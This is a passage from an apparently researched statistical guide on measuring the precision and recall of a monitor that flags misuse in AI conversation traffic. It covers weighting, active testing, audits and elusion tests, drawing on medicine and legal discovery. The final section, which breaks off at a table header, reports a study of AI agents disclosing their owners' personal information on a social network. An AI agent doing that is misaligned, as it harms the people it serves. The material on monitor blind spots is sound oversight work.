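A tester who picks real conversations by their monitor scores can still use inverse-probability weighting to estimate precision and recall for the full traffic, if the selection probabilities were recorded.

### The procedure

The tester first gives every conversation in the target traffic a selection probability, then picks conversations at random with those probabilities. The probabilities can depend on anything known before labelling, such as the monitor's score or the conversation's length. The tester stores each probability next to the label, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it after the scores or selection rules change. If several rules run side by side, the tester stores the probability that at least one of them picks the conversation. For two independent rules with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001, that is 1 − 0.9 × 0.999, or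 10.09%.

Each labelled conversation gets a weight of one divided by its selection probability. The estimates are then:

- precision = weight of flagged misuse / weight of all flagged conversations
- recall = weight of flagged misuse / weight of all misuse

Suppose the tester of the running monitor labels half of band A, a fifth of band B, a tenth of band C and nothing in band D. On average, the labels come out like this:

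| Score band | Flagged | Labelled | Misuse found | Weight | Conversations represented | Misuse represented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | 400 | 240 | 2 | 800 | 480 |
| B | yes | 440 | 24 | 5 | 2,200 | 120 |
| C | no | 700 | 14 | 10 | 7,000 | 140 |
| D | no | 0 | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |

If every label counts equally, 264 of the 840 flagged conversations are misuse, a precision of 31%, and the monitor catches 264 of the 278 known cases, a recall of 95%. With weights, precision is 600/3,000, or 20%, and recall is 600/740, or 81%. The true figures are 20% and 60%. Weighting removes all the error in precision but only part of the error in recall. The rest is due to the coverage gap in band D, which has 260 cases of misuse and no labels.

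The usual error bars don't show the gap. The 81% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 73% to 89% and excludes the true value. The interval reflects only random sampling error within bands A to C.

*PinSieve* (2026) describes the same calculation in a production system that sorts content by quality. People label most of the items that the system escalates, but only a sample of those it passes automatically. The operators estimate the miss rate by dividing the total weight of the problem items that were passed automatically by the total weight of all problem items. They take the weights from logged audit probabilities and report the unweighted figures as a secondary check.

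### Why the totals are unbiased and the ratios only nearly so

Let conversation *i* have selection probability πᵢ, and let yᵢ be 1 if it is misuse and 0 if it is not. The conversation adds yᵢ/πᵢ to the weighted count of misuse if the tester labels it, and nothing otherwise. Its average contribution is therefore πᵢ × yᵢ/πᵢ = yᵢ, which is what it would add if the tester labelled every conversation. So the weighted count is correct on average whatever probabilities the tester chose, as long as none is zero. Statisticians call it the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, after a 1952 paper.

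Precision and recall are ratios of such totals, and the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. The difference can be large when a few labels have most of the weight. Suppose the tester tries to close the coverage gap by labelling 1,000 random examples from band D, each with a weight of 990, and the other bands give the same results as above.

| Misuse found in band D | Chance | Estimated misuse in all traffic | Estimated recall |
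|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 740 | 81% |
| 1 | 20% | 1,730 | 35% |
| 2 | 2.7% | 2,720 | 22% |
| 3 or more | 0.2% | 3,710 or more | 16% or less |

The estimated total averages 1,000, the correct value. Estimated recall averages 70%, but true recall is 60%, and no single outcome comes near that. With 100,000 labels from band D, each with a weight of 9.9, estimated recall would average 60.1%. Marchant and Rubinstein prove that weighted estimates of precision and recall converge on the true values as the number of labels grows, if the weights do not become too extreme.

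In *AMLworld-Compact*, Nitarach, Ngampornsukswadi and colleagues (2026) show how much reweighting can change a model's measured precision. They tested language models on detecting money laundering, using a dataset of about a million simulated transfers, of which 0.12% are illicit. They already had the true labels, but running a language model on every transfer would have cost too much. They therefore kept all 1,251 illicit transfers and sampled 2,502 harmless ones, favouring those that simpler classifiers scored as suspicious. On this subset, a model that flags everything has a precision of 33.3%. Reweighting lowers this to 0.123%, its precision on the full data.

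Seven open-weight language models had unweighted F1 scores of 41% to 51% on the subset, but their weighted precision was only 0.94 to 1.03 times the base rate, so their flags were hardly more informative than random ones. Recall had no sampling error because the subset included every illicit case. A monitoring team can't select its subset this way because it doesn't know in advance which conversations are misuse.

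### Large weights and effective sample size

A common way to measure what unequal weights cost is the effective sample size, in a version named after the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all weights are equal, the effective size is the number of labels. For the 1,540 labels from bands A to C, it is 1,211. Adding the 1,000 labels from band D increases the set to 2,540 labels but reduces its effective size to 1,020.

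Even an effective sample size of 1,020 is far too high for recall, which depends only on the labelled misuse. The 278 cases from bands A to C have an effective sample size of 185, and adding one case from band D with a weight of 990 would reduce it to about 3. A tester should therefore calculate the effective sample size separately for the labels that each measure uses.

*PinSieve*'s operators clip extreme weights, meaning they cap them at some maximum. Clipping steadies the estimate but brings back part of the bias. If the tester caps the weights in band D at 100, a single case there lowers estimated recall from 81% to 71%, rather than to 35%. But estimated recall then averages 79%, because each label from band D stands for 100 conversations when it should stand for 990. Large weights usually belong to conversations that the monitor scored low, so clipping tends to make recall look too high.

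### The same correction in medicine

Begg and Greenes's correction for verification bias is inverse-probability weighting with two groups, patients who tested positive and those who tested negative. In the heart-scan data, doctors checked 427 of the 1,423 positives, so each checked positive represents 3.33 patients. They checked 44 of the 1,265 negatives, so each checked negative represents 28.75. Among the checked patients, 195 positives and 5 negatives had the disease. These represent 650 and 144 diseased patients respectively, which gives a sensitivity of 650/794, or 81.9%.

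Begg and Greenes do the same calculation in a different order. They multiply the number of positives by the share of checked positives who have the disease, 1,423 × 195/427, which equals the weighted count, 195 × 1,423/427. They do the same for the negatives. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* also describes the method as inverse weighting, in which the checked patients are used to estimate the numbers for the unchecked ones. *Bayesian Estimation of Combined Accuracy for Tests with Verification Bias* uses finer groups, based on patients' results on two tests. Doctors had checked 109 of the 111 patients with one pair of results, so the 8 diseased patients among those 109 count as 8 × 111/109, or 8.15.

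Two groups, flagged and unflagged, are enough only if selection is random within each group. In the running example, bands A and B are both flagged, but the tester labelled half of band A and only a fifth of band B. A two-group correction would give all 840 flagged labels the same weight, 3,000/840, and leave precision at the wrong value of 31%. It would also treat the 700 labels from band C as a random sample of all 997,000 unflagged conversations, so it would estimate nearly 20,000 missed cases and a recall of 4.5%. The weights have to match how the tester selected examples. When Arifin and Yusof also grouped the heart patients by whether they were 60 or older, corrected sensitivity rose to 84.0% and precision fell slightly, to 44.4%.

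Corrected recall is also much less certain than raw recall. Without correction, the 95% confidence interval for the heart scan's sensitivity is 95% to nearly 100%. With correction, it is 68% to 93%, mainly because the estimate depends on five diseased patients with negative scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* reports that such corrections fail when there are few false negatives. In its hypothetical example, 500 people are screened for cancer. Doctors biopsy 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans and find 50 cancers. They also biopsy 40 of the 400 with normal scans and find 5. Raw sensitivity is 91%, and weighting lowers it to 57%. Finding one fewer cancer among the normal scans would raise the weighted figure to 63%, and finding one more would lower it to 53%.

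### Choosing each label in the light of earlier ones

A tester can often do better by labelling in stages. If the first hundred labels show that the monitor misses misuse written in code, the tester may then label more conversations that contain code. The selection probabilities then change as labelling proceeds, and a labelled conversation cannot be selected again.

Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias in Active Learning*, show that the obvious weight, 1/(N·q), is wrong in this case. Here *N* is the number of conversations in the pool and *q* is the chance that a particular conversation is picked next. Suppose we draw two conversations at random from a pool of three, one of which the monitor misclassifies. At the first draw *q* is 1/3, so the weight is 1. At the second draw only two conversations remain, so *q* is 1/2 and the weight is 2/3. On average, the estimated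 error rate is (1 × 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3)/2, or 28%, while the true rate is 33%.

Farquhar and colleagues correct this with the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE. If the tester plans *M* labels in total, the weight of the *m*-th label is

v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1)·q) − 1)

and the estimate is the average, over all *M* labels, of the weight times the quantity of interest. When every remaining conversation is equally likely, *q* equals 1/(N − m + 1) and every weight is 1, so the estimate is an ordinary average. The example above then gives 33%. When the pool is much larger than the number of labels, a conversation with ten times the average chance gets a weight of about 0.1, and one with a tenth of the average chance gets about 10. These weights average one, so multiplying them by N/M gives the number of conversations that each label stands for.

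Farquhar and colleagues prove that LURE gives unbiased estimates of any average over the pool, such as the share of traffic that is misuse or the share that is both misuse and flagged. Recall is the second share divided by the first, so its estimate is again only approximately unbiased.

The proof requires that every unlabelled conversation always has some chance of being chosen next for labelling. If some conversations can never be chosen, the estimate is too low, on average, by exactly their contribution. In the running example, leaving out band D would understate the number of missed cases by 260.

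Many active learning methods break this rule because they always take the highest-ranked conversation. Farquhar and colleagues suggest turning the ranking into probabilities, or picking a random conversation some of the time. The second option is simple but wastes labels. Suppose a tester labels 1,000 of the million conversations, taking the top-ranked one 90% of the time and a random one 10% of the time. The top-ranked picks were nearly certain to be chosen, so each gets a weight of 0.001 or less. The estimate therefore depends almost entirely on the roughly 100 random picks, each with a weight of about 10. A scheme that spreads its probabilities more evenly makes better use of the same number of labels.

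These weights may be unnecessary when the labels are used for training. Farquhar and colleagues found that correcting the bias could be useless or even harmful when training a neural network, although it helped with simpler models such as linear regression.

### Active testing

Active testing uses LURE to measure a model's performance with fewer labels. A second model, the surrogate, predicts the label of every item in the pool, and the tester favours items on which the tested model would do badly if those predictions were right. LURE then corrects the estimate for that preference.

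Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models*, reduced the computation enough to make this practical for large models. They built each surrogate by putting a few labelled examples in its prompt, and did not update it afterwards. On four text classification tasks, including hate speech, with up to 400 labels, the median error of the estimates was 32% lower than with random sampling. Typical reductions were between 25% and 50%, and the largest was about 80%. A surrogate with 7 billion parameters worked well for testing a model with 70 billion.

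The method did badly in one case, when the 70-billion-parameter surrogate chose which items to label from a set of film reviews to test a model of the same size. Berrada and colleagues looked at the 45 reviews on which the tested model had been most confidently wrong and found that 75% were mislabelled. The problem disappeared once they removed the items with very high losses. Active testing selects items where a model and its labels seem likely to disagree, so it also picks up mislabelled items, and the weights can magnify their effect.

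Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, add a correction based on cheap predicted labels for the whole pool. Suppose the predicted labels imply that the tested model is wrong on 10% of the pool, but on 14% of the weighted sample. The sample probably contains too many hard items, so a raw estimate of 15% should come down by four points, to 11%. In general,

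corrected estimate = LURE estimate − λ × (predicted error in the weighted sample − predicted error in the pool)

The term in brackets averages zero, so the estimate stays unbiased for any fixed λ, even if the predicted labels are poor. At the best λ, the correction multiplies the variance by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the raw estimate and the term in brackets. A correlation of 0.9 would cut the variance by 81%. A badly chosen λ raises the variance, so Ashouritaklimi and colleagues suggest λ = 1 for good predictions and λ = 0.5 as a cautious choice. Estimating λ from the labels introduces a small bias, which vanishes as the number of labels grows.

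They ran 1,000 trials with up to 500 labels on each of several tables of numerical data and image collections. The corrected method had a lower median error than random sampling, plain LURE and a rival method in nearly every case. The rival, which uses the surrogate's predictions in place of most labels, sometimes did better when there were very few labels. On the image collections, random sampling beat plain LURE, probably because the surrogate was poor at predicting where the tested model would fail. Weights guarantee that the estimate is correct on average, but if the selection probabilities are based on poor predictions, the estimate can be less certain than one from a random sample of the same size.

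### Rare behaviour

The classes in these active-testing experiments were far more common than misuse is in real traffic. For instance, about 11% of the hate speech dataset was hateful. Marchant and Rubinstein designed their method for much rarer classes. It draws labels in batches. After each batch, it updates a model of where the positives are and recalculates the selection probabilities.

They tested the method on seven pools of up to 676,267 items, with as many as 3,381 negatives for every positive, and repeated each experiment 1,000 times. After 2,000 labels, the method's error in estimating F1 was the lowest or tied for the lowest on six of the seven pools. One pool contained 53,753 pairs of product records, with about 1,075 non-matches for every match. On that pool, the mean squared error of random sampling was at least ten times larger than that of methods that favoured likely matches.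 Sampling each score band in proportion to its size was about as bad, because the small bands that hold most of the positives still get few labels. Random sampling was competitive on less imbalanced pools.

*An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) tests a simpler design that takes the same number of labels from every score band. The tool's classifier looks for paragraphs about wages in notes of conversations with firms. Its recall on the full simulated data was 0.950. Across 1,000 simulated draws, weighted estimates from 60 labels in each of ten bands averaged 0.951 with a spread of 0.014, while estimates from random sampling averaged 0.952 with a spread of 0.034. Score bands do not always help. In *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026), which compared methods using 100 to 600 labels, ordinary stratified sampling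 at best matched random sampling, and a version that adapted to earlier labels raised or lowered the error by at most about 14%.

Marchant and Rubinstein also derive the selection probabilities that make an estimate as precise as possible. For recall, a conversation's chance of selection should be proportional to the square root of its probability of being misuse, multiplied by (1 − recall) if the monitor flagged it and by recall if it did not. In the running example, a conversation in band A should have about 32 times the chance of one in band D. But band D is so large that it should still receive about 90% of the labels, and bands A and B together about 4%, whereas most testers would give most of the labels to A and B.

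Even with these ideal probabilities, a standard error of five percentage points requires about 46,000 labels, compared with 96,000 for random sampling. The number falls by only about half because the score is of so little help in finding the 260 cases in band D. A second signal that separated the conversations in band D that are more likely to be cases from those that are less likely would reduce the number further.

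### Pinterest's sampling system

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a weighted sampling system that Pinterest has run every day for more than a year. The system estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a given policy. A language model that can read images labels the sampled items, and its mistakes need a separate correction. The system measures the base rate, not a monitor's recall, but the same sample could be used to estimate recall if the system also recorded which items the monitor flagged.

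Each item *j* gets a sampling weight, which here sets its chance of selection and is not the inverse of it:

sampling weight = Cⱼ^ν × (sⱼ^γ + ε)

Cⱼ is the number of views and sⱼ is a risk score from Pinterest's safety models. In production both exponents, ν and γ, are 1, so an item's chance of selection rises in proportion to its views and roughly in proportion to its score. The small constant ε keeps every item's chance above zero. New items without a score get a typical one, such as the day's median, so that they can be selected too.

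If pⱼ is the item's sampling weight divided by the sum of all sampling weights, the estimate is

share of violating views = (sum of Cⱼ/pⱼ over violating items in the sample) / (sum of Cⱼ/pⱼ over all items in the sample)

This is a ratio estimator, like weighted precision. The system stores every sampled item with its weight, and reports the effective sample size and the number of violating items with the result. To draw the sample without holding all the traffic in memory, it computes −log(*U*)/weight for each item as it arrives, where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1. It keeps the items with the smallest values, and uses the cut-off value to approximate each item's chance of being included.

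Sampling by both views and score, rather than views alone, raised the share of violating items in the sample by a factor of 6 to 11, depending on the policy. To find out how much the score should influence selection, Dobi and colleagues simulated 300,000 items, about 0.5% of them violating, and drew samples of 10,000 with different values of γ.

| γ | Width of confidence interval, relative to γ = 1 | Violating share of sample | Effective sample size, as share of labels |
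|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (score ignored) | about 1.85 | 0.5% | not reported |
| 1 | 1 | 1.9% | 0.43 |
| 2 | about 0.85 | not reported | 0.08 |
| 4 | 2.9 | 20% | about 0.01 |

Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the interval by about 46%, and raising it to 2 narrowed it by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, the sample held about 2,000 violating items, but its 10,000 labels gave only as much precision as about 100 equally weighted ones, because a few items with tiny selection probabilities dominated each estimate. The average estimate over 500 trials was also 7.5% too high, but it was within 1% of the true value for γ up to 2. Dobi and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest γ that finds enough violating items.

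They also made the score less accurate, as happens when a safety model goes out of date. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the true value on average, but the intervals widened by 27% with moderate drift and 63% with severe drift. The effective sample size hardly changed, so it would not have revealed this loss of precision. Pinterest tracks it alongside the number of violating items in the sample, because a fall in that number did reveal the loss. When the company updates a scoring model, it draws samples with the old and the new scores and checks that the two estimates agree.

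The simulation is an easier case than the running example. Fewer than one in 1,000 of its violating items score below 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, while more than half of its harmless items do. The monitor in the running example gives its lowest scores to more than a quarter of the misuse. With such a monitor, sampling that strongly favours high scores would leave band D with very few labels, each with a very large weight.

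### When nobody recorded the probabilities

If reviewers picked the examples by hand or the logs are gone, the tester has to estimate the selection probabilities from features of the conversations. If the scores are still available, the simplest estimate is the fraction of conversations in each score band that have labels. In the running example, 400 of the 800 conversations in band A have labels, so the estimated probability is one half and the weight is 2, the same as the recorded value.

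Reweighting works only if, among conversations with the same features, the choice of which to label did not depend on whether they were misuse. A tester cannot confirm this from the labels, but can report a range if they can limit how strongly the choice depended on misuse. For example, if misuse in band B was between half as likely and twice as likely to be labelled as harmless conversations were, the monitor's precision lies between 18% and 24%. Arifin and Yusof trace this approach to Zhou's extension of the Begg and Greenes method. In the heart data, a model that lets the decision to check a patient depend on the disease itself puts sensitivity at 71.2%, about eleven percentage points below the standard correction.

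When there are many features, the tester can train a classifier to distinguish the labelled conversations from the traffic as a whole. If the classifier rates a labelled conversation as much more typical of the traffic than of the label set, conversations like it are underrepresented among the labels, and it gets a large weight. The weight is a density ratio, which is the frequency of such conversations in the traffic divided by their frequency among the labels.

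In *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems*, Naranjo-Alcazar, Mesaros and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model that recognises 15 kinds of place, such as indoor spaces and vehicles, from ten-second recordings. All 1,620 recordings had labels, so the researchers knew the true accuracy. They selected between 50 and 1,550 recordings with each of five strategies and repeated this 500 times. They then calculated density ratios from the model's internal representation of each recording in three ways: logistic regression, kernel density estimation (which smooths the recordings into an estimated distribution) and distances to nearest neighbours.

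| How the labelled recordings were chosen | Result of weighting |
|---|---|
| At random | Kernel density and nearest neighbours slightly overstated accuracy in small samples |
| As different from each other as possible | All three raised an estimate that was too low; logistic regression came closest |
| One typical recording from each cluster | Kernel density and nearest neighbours worked well; logistic regression overshot |
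| Where the model was least certain | None of the three corrected the estimate |

A variant of the second strategy that also favoured common types of recording gave much the same result. The failure in the last row matches Kottke and colleagues' simulation, and it matters most for monitors because uncertainty sampling is so common. The experiment measured accuracy over equally common classes, so recall on a rare behaviour would probably be even harder to recover.

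Naranjo-Alcazar and colleagues could tell which method worked because they knew the true accuracy. The best method also changed with the selection strategy. A tester who knows neither the true accuracy nor how the labels were chosen has no sound basis for preferring one set of estimated weights to another.

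## Random audits of unflagged traffic

A tester who can pay for new labels can audit a random sample of unflagged traffic instead of working out how someone chose the existing labels. Every unflagged item then has a known, nonzero chance of selection. The method is simple, but misses are so rare that a small audit reveals very little about recall.

### The procedure

The tester first writes down which traffic the accuracy claim covers, over what period, and whether it counts messages, conversations or users. The unit can change recall a great deal. Suppose the 1,000 misuse conversations in the running example come from 200 users with five each, and the monitor catches 60% of the conversations. If each conversation has an independent 60% chance of being caught, the monitor flags at least one conversation from 99% of users. If it catches every conversation from some users and none from the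 rest, it flags only 60% of users. To measure recall per user, the tester should draw users at random, because a random draw of conversations over-represents users with many conversations.

The tester then draws the sample with a random number generator, before anyone tunes the monitor or its threshold on that traffic. The sample and any near-copies of its conversations should stay out of training. Otherwise the monitor may do better on the sample than on new traffic.

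Labellers should not know the monitor's verdict, because it may influence theirs. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (Lambros and Wilson, 2026) tested how well three language models sorted security incidents into categories. A reviewer labelled each incident from its text alone, then looked at the models' votes and made a final decision. The votes may have swayed the final decision, so a tester who copies this procedure should also keep the first label.

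Labellers who know that a batch contains only unflagged conversations also know the monitor's verdict on each one. Grossman and Cormack (2020), in *Vetting and Validation of AI-Enabled Tools for Electronic Discovery*, advise lawyers who check document-search software to mix the documents it selected with those it rejected, because even the order of documents can influence a reviewer. A monitoring team can mix its unflagged sample with flagged conversations, which it needs to label anyway to measure precision.

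Finally, the tester repeats the audit with a fresh sample as the traffic changes.

### All traffic or unflagged traffic only

In an audit of all traffic, recall is the share of the misuse in the sample that the monitor flagged. In an audit of unflagged traffic, the tester estimates the number of missed cases and combines it with the number of true flags, which comes from labelling the flagged conversations:

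recall = true flags / (true flags + share of misuse in the unflagged sample × number of unflagged conversations)

Lawyers call this kind of audit an elusion test. In electronic discovery, the parties to a lawsuit search their files for documents they have to hand over. In an elusion test, they check a random sample of the documents the search did not return for relevant ones. The elusion rate is the share of all unreturned documents that are relevant. For the monitor in the running example, it is 400/997,000, or 0.04%.

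A low elusion rate is not evidence of high recall, since it can also result from relevant items being rare. Grossman and Cormack give the example of a collection in which 1% of the documents are relevant. A review that discards every document finds none of the relevant ones but has an elusion rate of 1%. In the running example, a monitor that never raised a flag would have an elusion rate of 0.1%.

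Auditing only unflagged traffic saves some labels. For a standard error of five percentage points, the tester of the running monitor would need about 57,000 unflagged labels plus labels for the 3,000 flags, compared with 96,000 labels for an audit of all traffic. With all the flags labelled, the number of unflagged labels needed is roughly the number for a full audit multiplied by the monitor's recall, so the saving shrinks as recall rises. After a full audit, the tester can also reuse the labels to test any other monitor on the same traffic.

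### What a small audit can show

In the earlier example, the tester labels all 3,000 flagged conversations and 1,000 random unflagged ones. There is a 67% chance that the unflagged sample contains none of the 400 missed cases.

A random audit that finds no misuse only sets an upper limit on how much there is. If a share *p* of the unflagged conversations is misuse, the chance that *n* random ones contain none is (1−p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−np). This chance falls to 5% when *np* is about 3, so a tester who finds no misuse in *n* labelled conversations can be 95% confident that *p* is below 3/n. This is the rule of three, which *Missing data as data* credits to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 1,000 labels, the limit is 0.3%, or up to about 3,000 missed cases among the 997,000 unflagged conversations. The tester then knows only that recall is above 600/3,600, or about 17%.

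Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that did not appear in trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the limit can make a side effect seem more frequent than it is. In this example, the limit is 3,000 missed cases, but the monitor missed 400. The rule also assumes that labellers recognise the behaviour when they see it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thoroughly researchers looked for harm when a trial reports none.

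The rule of three gives a one-sided limit, which puts the whole 5% risk of error at the upper end. A two-sided 95% interval allows 2.5% at each end, and its upper limit is about 3.7/n when the sample contains no finds. Grossman and Cormack use the two-sided interval when they conclude that the elusion rate could be as high as 0.23% after zero finds in 1,600 documents.

When the audit finds only a few cases, the tester needs an exact 95% confidence interval. The lower limit is the rate at which an audit would have a 2.5% chance of finding at least as many cases as this one did, and the upper limit is the rate at which it would have a 2.5% chance of finding that many or fewer. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus two standard errors, fails for small counts. It gives a negative lower limit when the audit finds one case and an interval of zero width when it finds none.

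| Unflagged labels | Missed cases found | Estimated recall | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 14% to 100% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 38% | 10% to 96% |
| 7,500 | 3 | 60% | 34% to 88% |
| 25,000 | 10 | 60% | 45% to 76% |
| 75,000 | 30 | 60% | 51% to 69% |

With 1,000 labels, no possible result gives an estimate near the true 60%. The estimate is 100% if the tester finds no cases, 38% if they find one and 23% if they find two. For the larger audits, the table shows the result when the tester finds about as many cases as expected. A tester who expects to find 30 cases needs about 75,000 labels, which take 6,250 hours to produce at five minutes each.

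Lawyers often use samples of about 2,400 documents because a standard calculator gives them a margin of error of two percentage points. Grossman and Cormack explain that this margin is a percentage of the whole collection. In the running example, two per cent of the traffic is 20,000 conversations, which is 20 times the number that involve misuse.

### Cronin and Vickers on small numbers of misses

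Medical researchers face the same shortage when they correct for verification bias. In Cronin and Vickers's hypothetical cancer screen, correction lowered sensitivity from 91% to 57%. The corrected figure depends on five cancers found among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* shows how that figure changes if the same 40 biopsies find fewer cancers.

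| Cancers among 40 biopsied patients with normal scans | Corrected sensitivity |
|---|---|
| 5 | 57% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 3 | 69% |
| 2 | 77% |
| 1 | 87% |
| 0 | 100% |

Each of these biopsied patients represents ten people with normal scans, so a single diagnosis can change the estimated sensitivity by more than ten points. Differences this large are quite likely to arise by chance. If 5 of 40 biopsies find cancer, the exact 95% interval for the cancer rate runs from 4% to 27%, which corresponds to a sensitivity from about 80% down to 38%.

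Cronin and Vickers then ran a simulation to see how often the correction goes wrong. They created 5,000 patients, about 10% of whom had the disease, and a test with a true AUC of 0.75. Patients with higher test scores were more likely to get the definitive check. The researchers applied the standard correction to the checked patients and repeated the process 2,000 times for each checking scheme.

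| Patients checked | Middle 95% of corrected AUCs | Share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, mostly high scores | 0.577 to 0.860 | 77% |
| 30%, mostly high scores | 0.677 to 0.813 | 89% |
| 60%, mostly high scores | 0.713 to 0.786 | 93% |
| 10%, spread more evenly | 0.677 to 0.820 | 93% |
| 60%, almost no low scores | 0.552 to 0.819 | 67% |

The corrected AUC was close to 0.75 on average in most of these schemes, but individual results varied widely. With 10% of patients checked, mostly those with high scores, the study of 5,000 patients was about as informative as a study of 100 in which doctors checked everyone. The last two rows show that the number of false negatives matters more than the total number of checks. Checking 60% of the patients gave worse results than checking 10% when the 60% included almost nobody with a low score.

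Cronin and Vickers found the same weakness in some published studies. One study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%, but it had found no false negatives, and just one would have lowered the figure to 70%. The estimate was much steadier in a heart study with 32 false negatives. Its corrected sensitivity was 65%, and would have been 68% with 25 false negatives or 62% with 40. This supports aiming to find about 30 false negatives in an audit.

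Confidence intervals may not reveal the problem. Many researchers calculate them by bootstrapping, which means redrawing samples from the data many times and seeing how the estimate varies. If the data contain no false negatives, the redrawn samples contain none either, so every one gives a sensitivity of 100%.

Cronin and Vickers suggest planning in advance to check a random sample of people who test negative, large enough to find an adequate number of false negatives. In medicine, this exposes healthy people to unnecessary procedures. For a monitoring team, the only obstacles are the work of reading the conversations and the limits on whose conversations it may read.

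### Elusion tests and their critics

Elusion tests became popular in law because relevant documents are often rare. *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* (2020), from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, argues that randomly sampling a whole collection then becomes too burdensome. It adds that an elusion test leaves nearly all of the reviewed documents available for training the software.

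The most detailed criticism comes from *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review* (O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues, 2024), in which experienced barristers searched 169,000 documents from a real Irish lawsuit using a commercial tool that ranks documents for review. The study estimated the recall of each search in three ways. First, the original reviewers did an elusion test on a sample of the documents that nobody had read. Second, an independent reviewer relabelled that sample. Third, an independent reviewer who could not see any earlier decisions labelled a sample from the whole collection, including documents the barristers had already accepted or rejected. All three estimates exist for six of the ten requests.

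| Request | Elusion test, original reviewers | Elusion test, independent reviewer | Blind sample of whole collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests gave recall 16 to 36 percentage points higher than the blind samples on five requests. O'Halloran and colleagues stress these five and call for lawyers to abandon the test. On request 4, however, the elusion test gave recall 14 points lower. On request 9, two people who read the same sample arrived at 91% and 40%. When a sample contains only a few relevant documents, a handful of judgements can decide the result. Two of the researchers, Grossman and Cormack, own the trademark on a rival tool that did better in the study.

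Part of the gap comes from the barristers' mistakes rather than from documents the software missed. The elusion tests counted all the barristers' judgements as correct, while the blind samples also caught their errors. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* (2026) gives a hypothetical example in which recall drops from 76% to 37% once the tester also samples the reviewed documents. Nearly the whole drop comes from 300,000 relevant documents that reviewers had read and wrongly rejected. The article also describes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave, in which an elusion test found no relevant documents and therefore gave a recall of 100%. A blind expert review of a random sample from the full collection gave 64%.

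Whether this objection applies to an AI monitor depends on whether the recall figure covers only the monitor's flags or the whole process, including the people who act on them. Those people's mistakes count as misses only if it covers the whole process. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss 100 of the running monitor's 600 true flags. The process then catches 500 of 1,000 cases, a recall of 50%. A tester who trusted the reviewers and audited only unflagged traffic would leave the 100 dismissed cases out of the total and calculate 500/900, or 56%.

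Definitions of the discard pile also differ. In a patent case about a neck-worn fan, summarised by the law firm Sidley, the pile included documents that reviewers had read and rejected. An elusion test on that pile can find wrongly rejected documents, but it still does not check whether the accepted ones were accepted correctly.

Courts have accepted elusion tests in some cases and required more in others. eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025) reports on a lawsuit over insulin prices in which Express Scripts proposed a validation sample that left out documents that had gone through quality control. The judge was concerned that recall estimated this way could be unreliable, and ordered a sample from the full set of documents. *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (2026), by Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, also recommends one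 sample across the full collection when a review combines several methods. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software.

Some lawyers use an elusion test only to decide whether a search is good enough. In an accept-on-zero test, the search passes if a sample of the discarded documents contains nothing relevant. *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* (Dimm, 2017) calculates that with a sample of about 12/*b* documents, where *b* is the base rate, a search with less than 70% recall has at most a 2.5% chance of passing. At the running example's base rate, the sample would be about 12,000 conversations. Measuring recall to within five percentage points with a random sample of all traffic would take about 400/*b*, or 400,000.

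The accept-on-zero test takes little work but fails too many good searches. A search with 90% recall would pass only 29% of the time. The tester can't repeat the test until it passes, because a search with 70% recall would then have a 22% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. The test is also easy to bias, since a reviewer who calls a single borderline document irrelevant can turn a fail into a pass. If the sample instead comes from the whole collection, a stricter or looser standard of relevance affects found and missed documents alike.

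Dimm proposes a test that samples the whole collection in stages, with pass and fail limits set in advance for each stage. To check for a recall of about 75%, the tester labels random documents until 25 relevant ones turn up. The search passes if it had already found at least 24 of them and fails if it had found 14 or fewer. Otherwise the tester continues to 50 relevant documents, then to 100, 200 and 400 if necessary. For the monitor, with its recall of 60%, the test would reach a result after an average of 53 cases of misuse, or about 53,000 random conversations. This is far fewer than 400,000, but the test mainly shows whether recall is above or below 75%.

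### An audit of posts by AI agents

*Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes a small audit of both flagged and unflagged posts. The study examined how often AI agents reveal personal information about their owners on Moltbook, a social network where agents post on their own. The language model Claude Haiku read 44,588 posts and flagged such disclosures with high or medium confidence. People then checked 600 flagged posts and 361 unflagged ones. The last column below scales up the number of disclosures in each sample to estimate the total for the whole group.

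| Group | Posts | Checked | Share checked | Disclosures in sample | Estimated disclosures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
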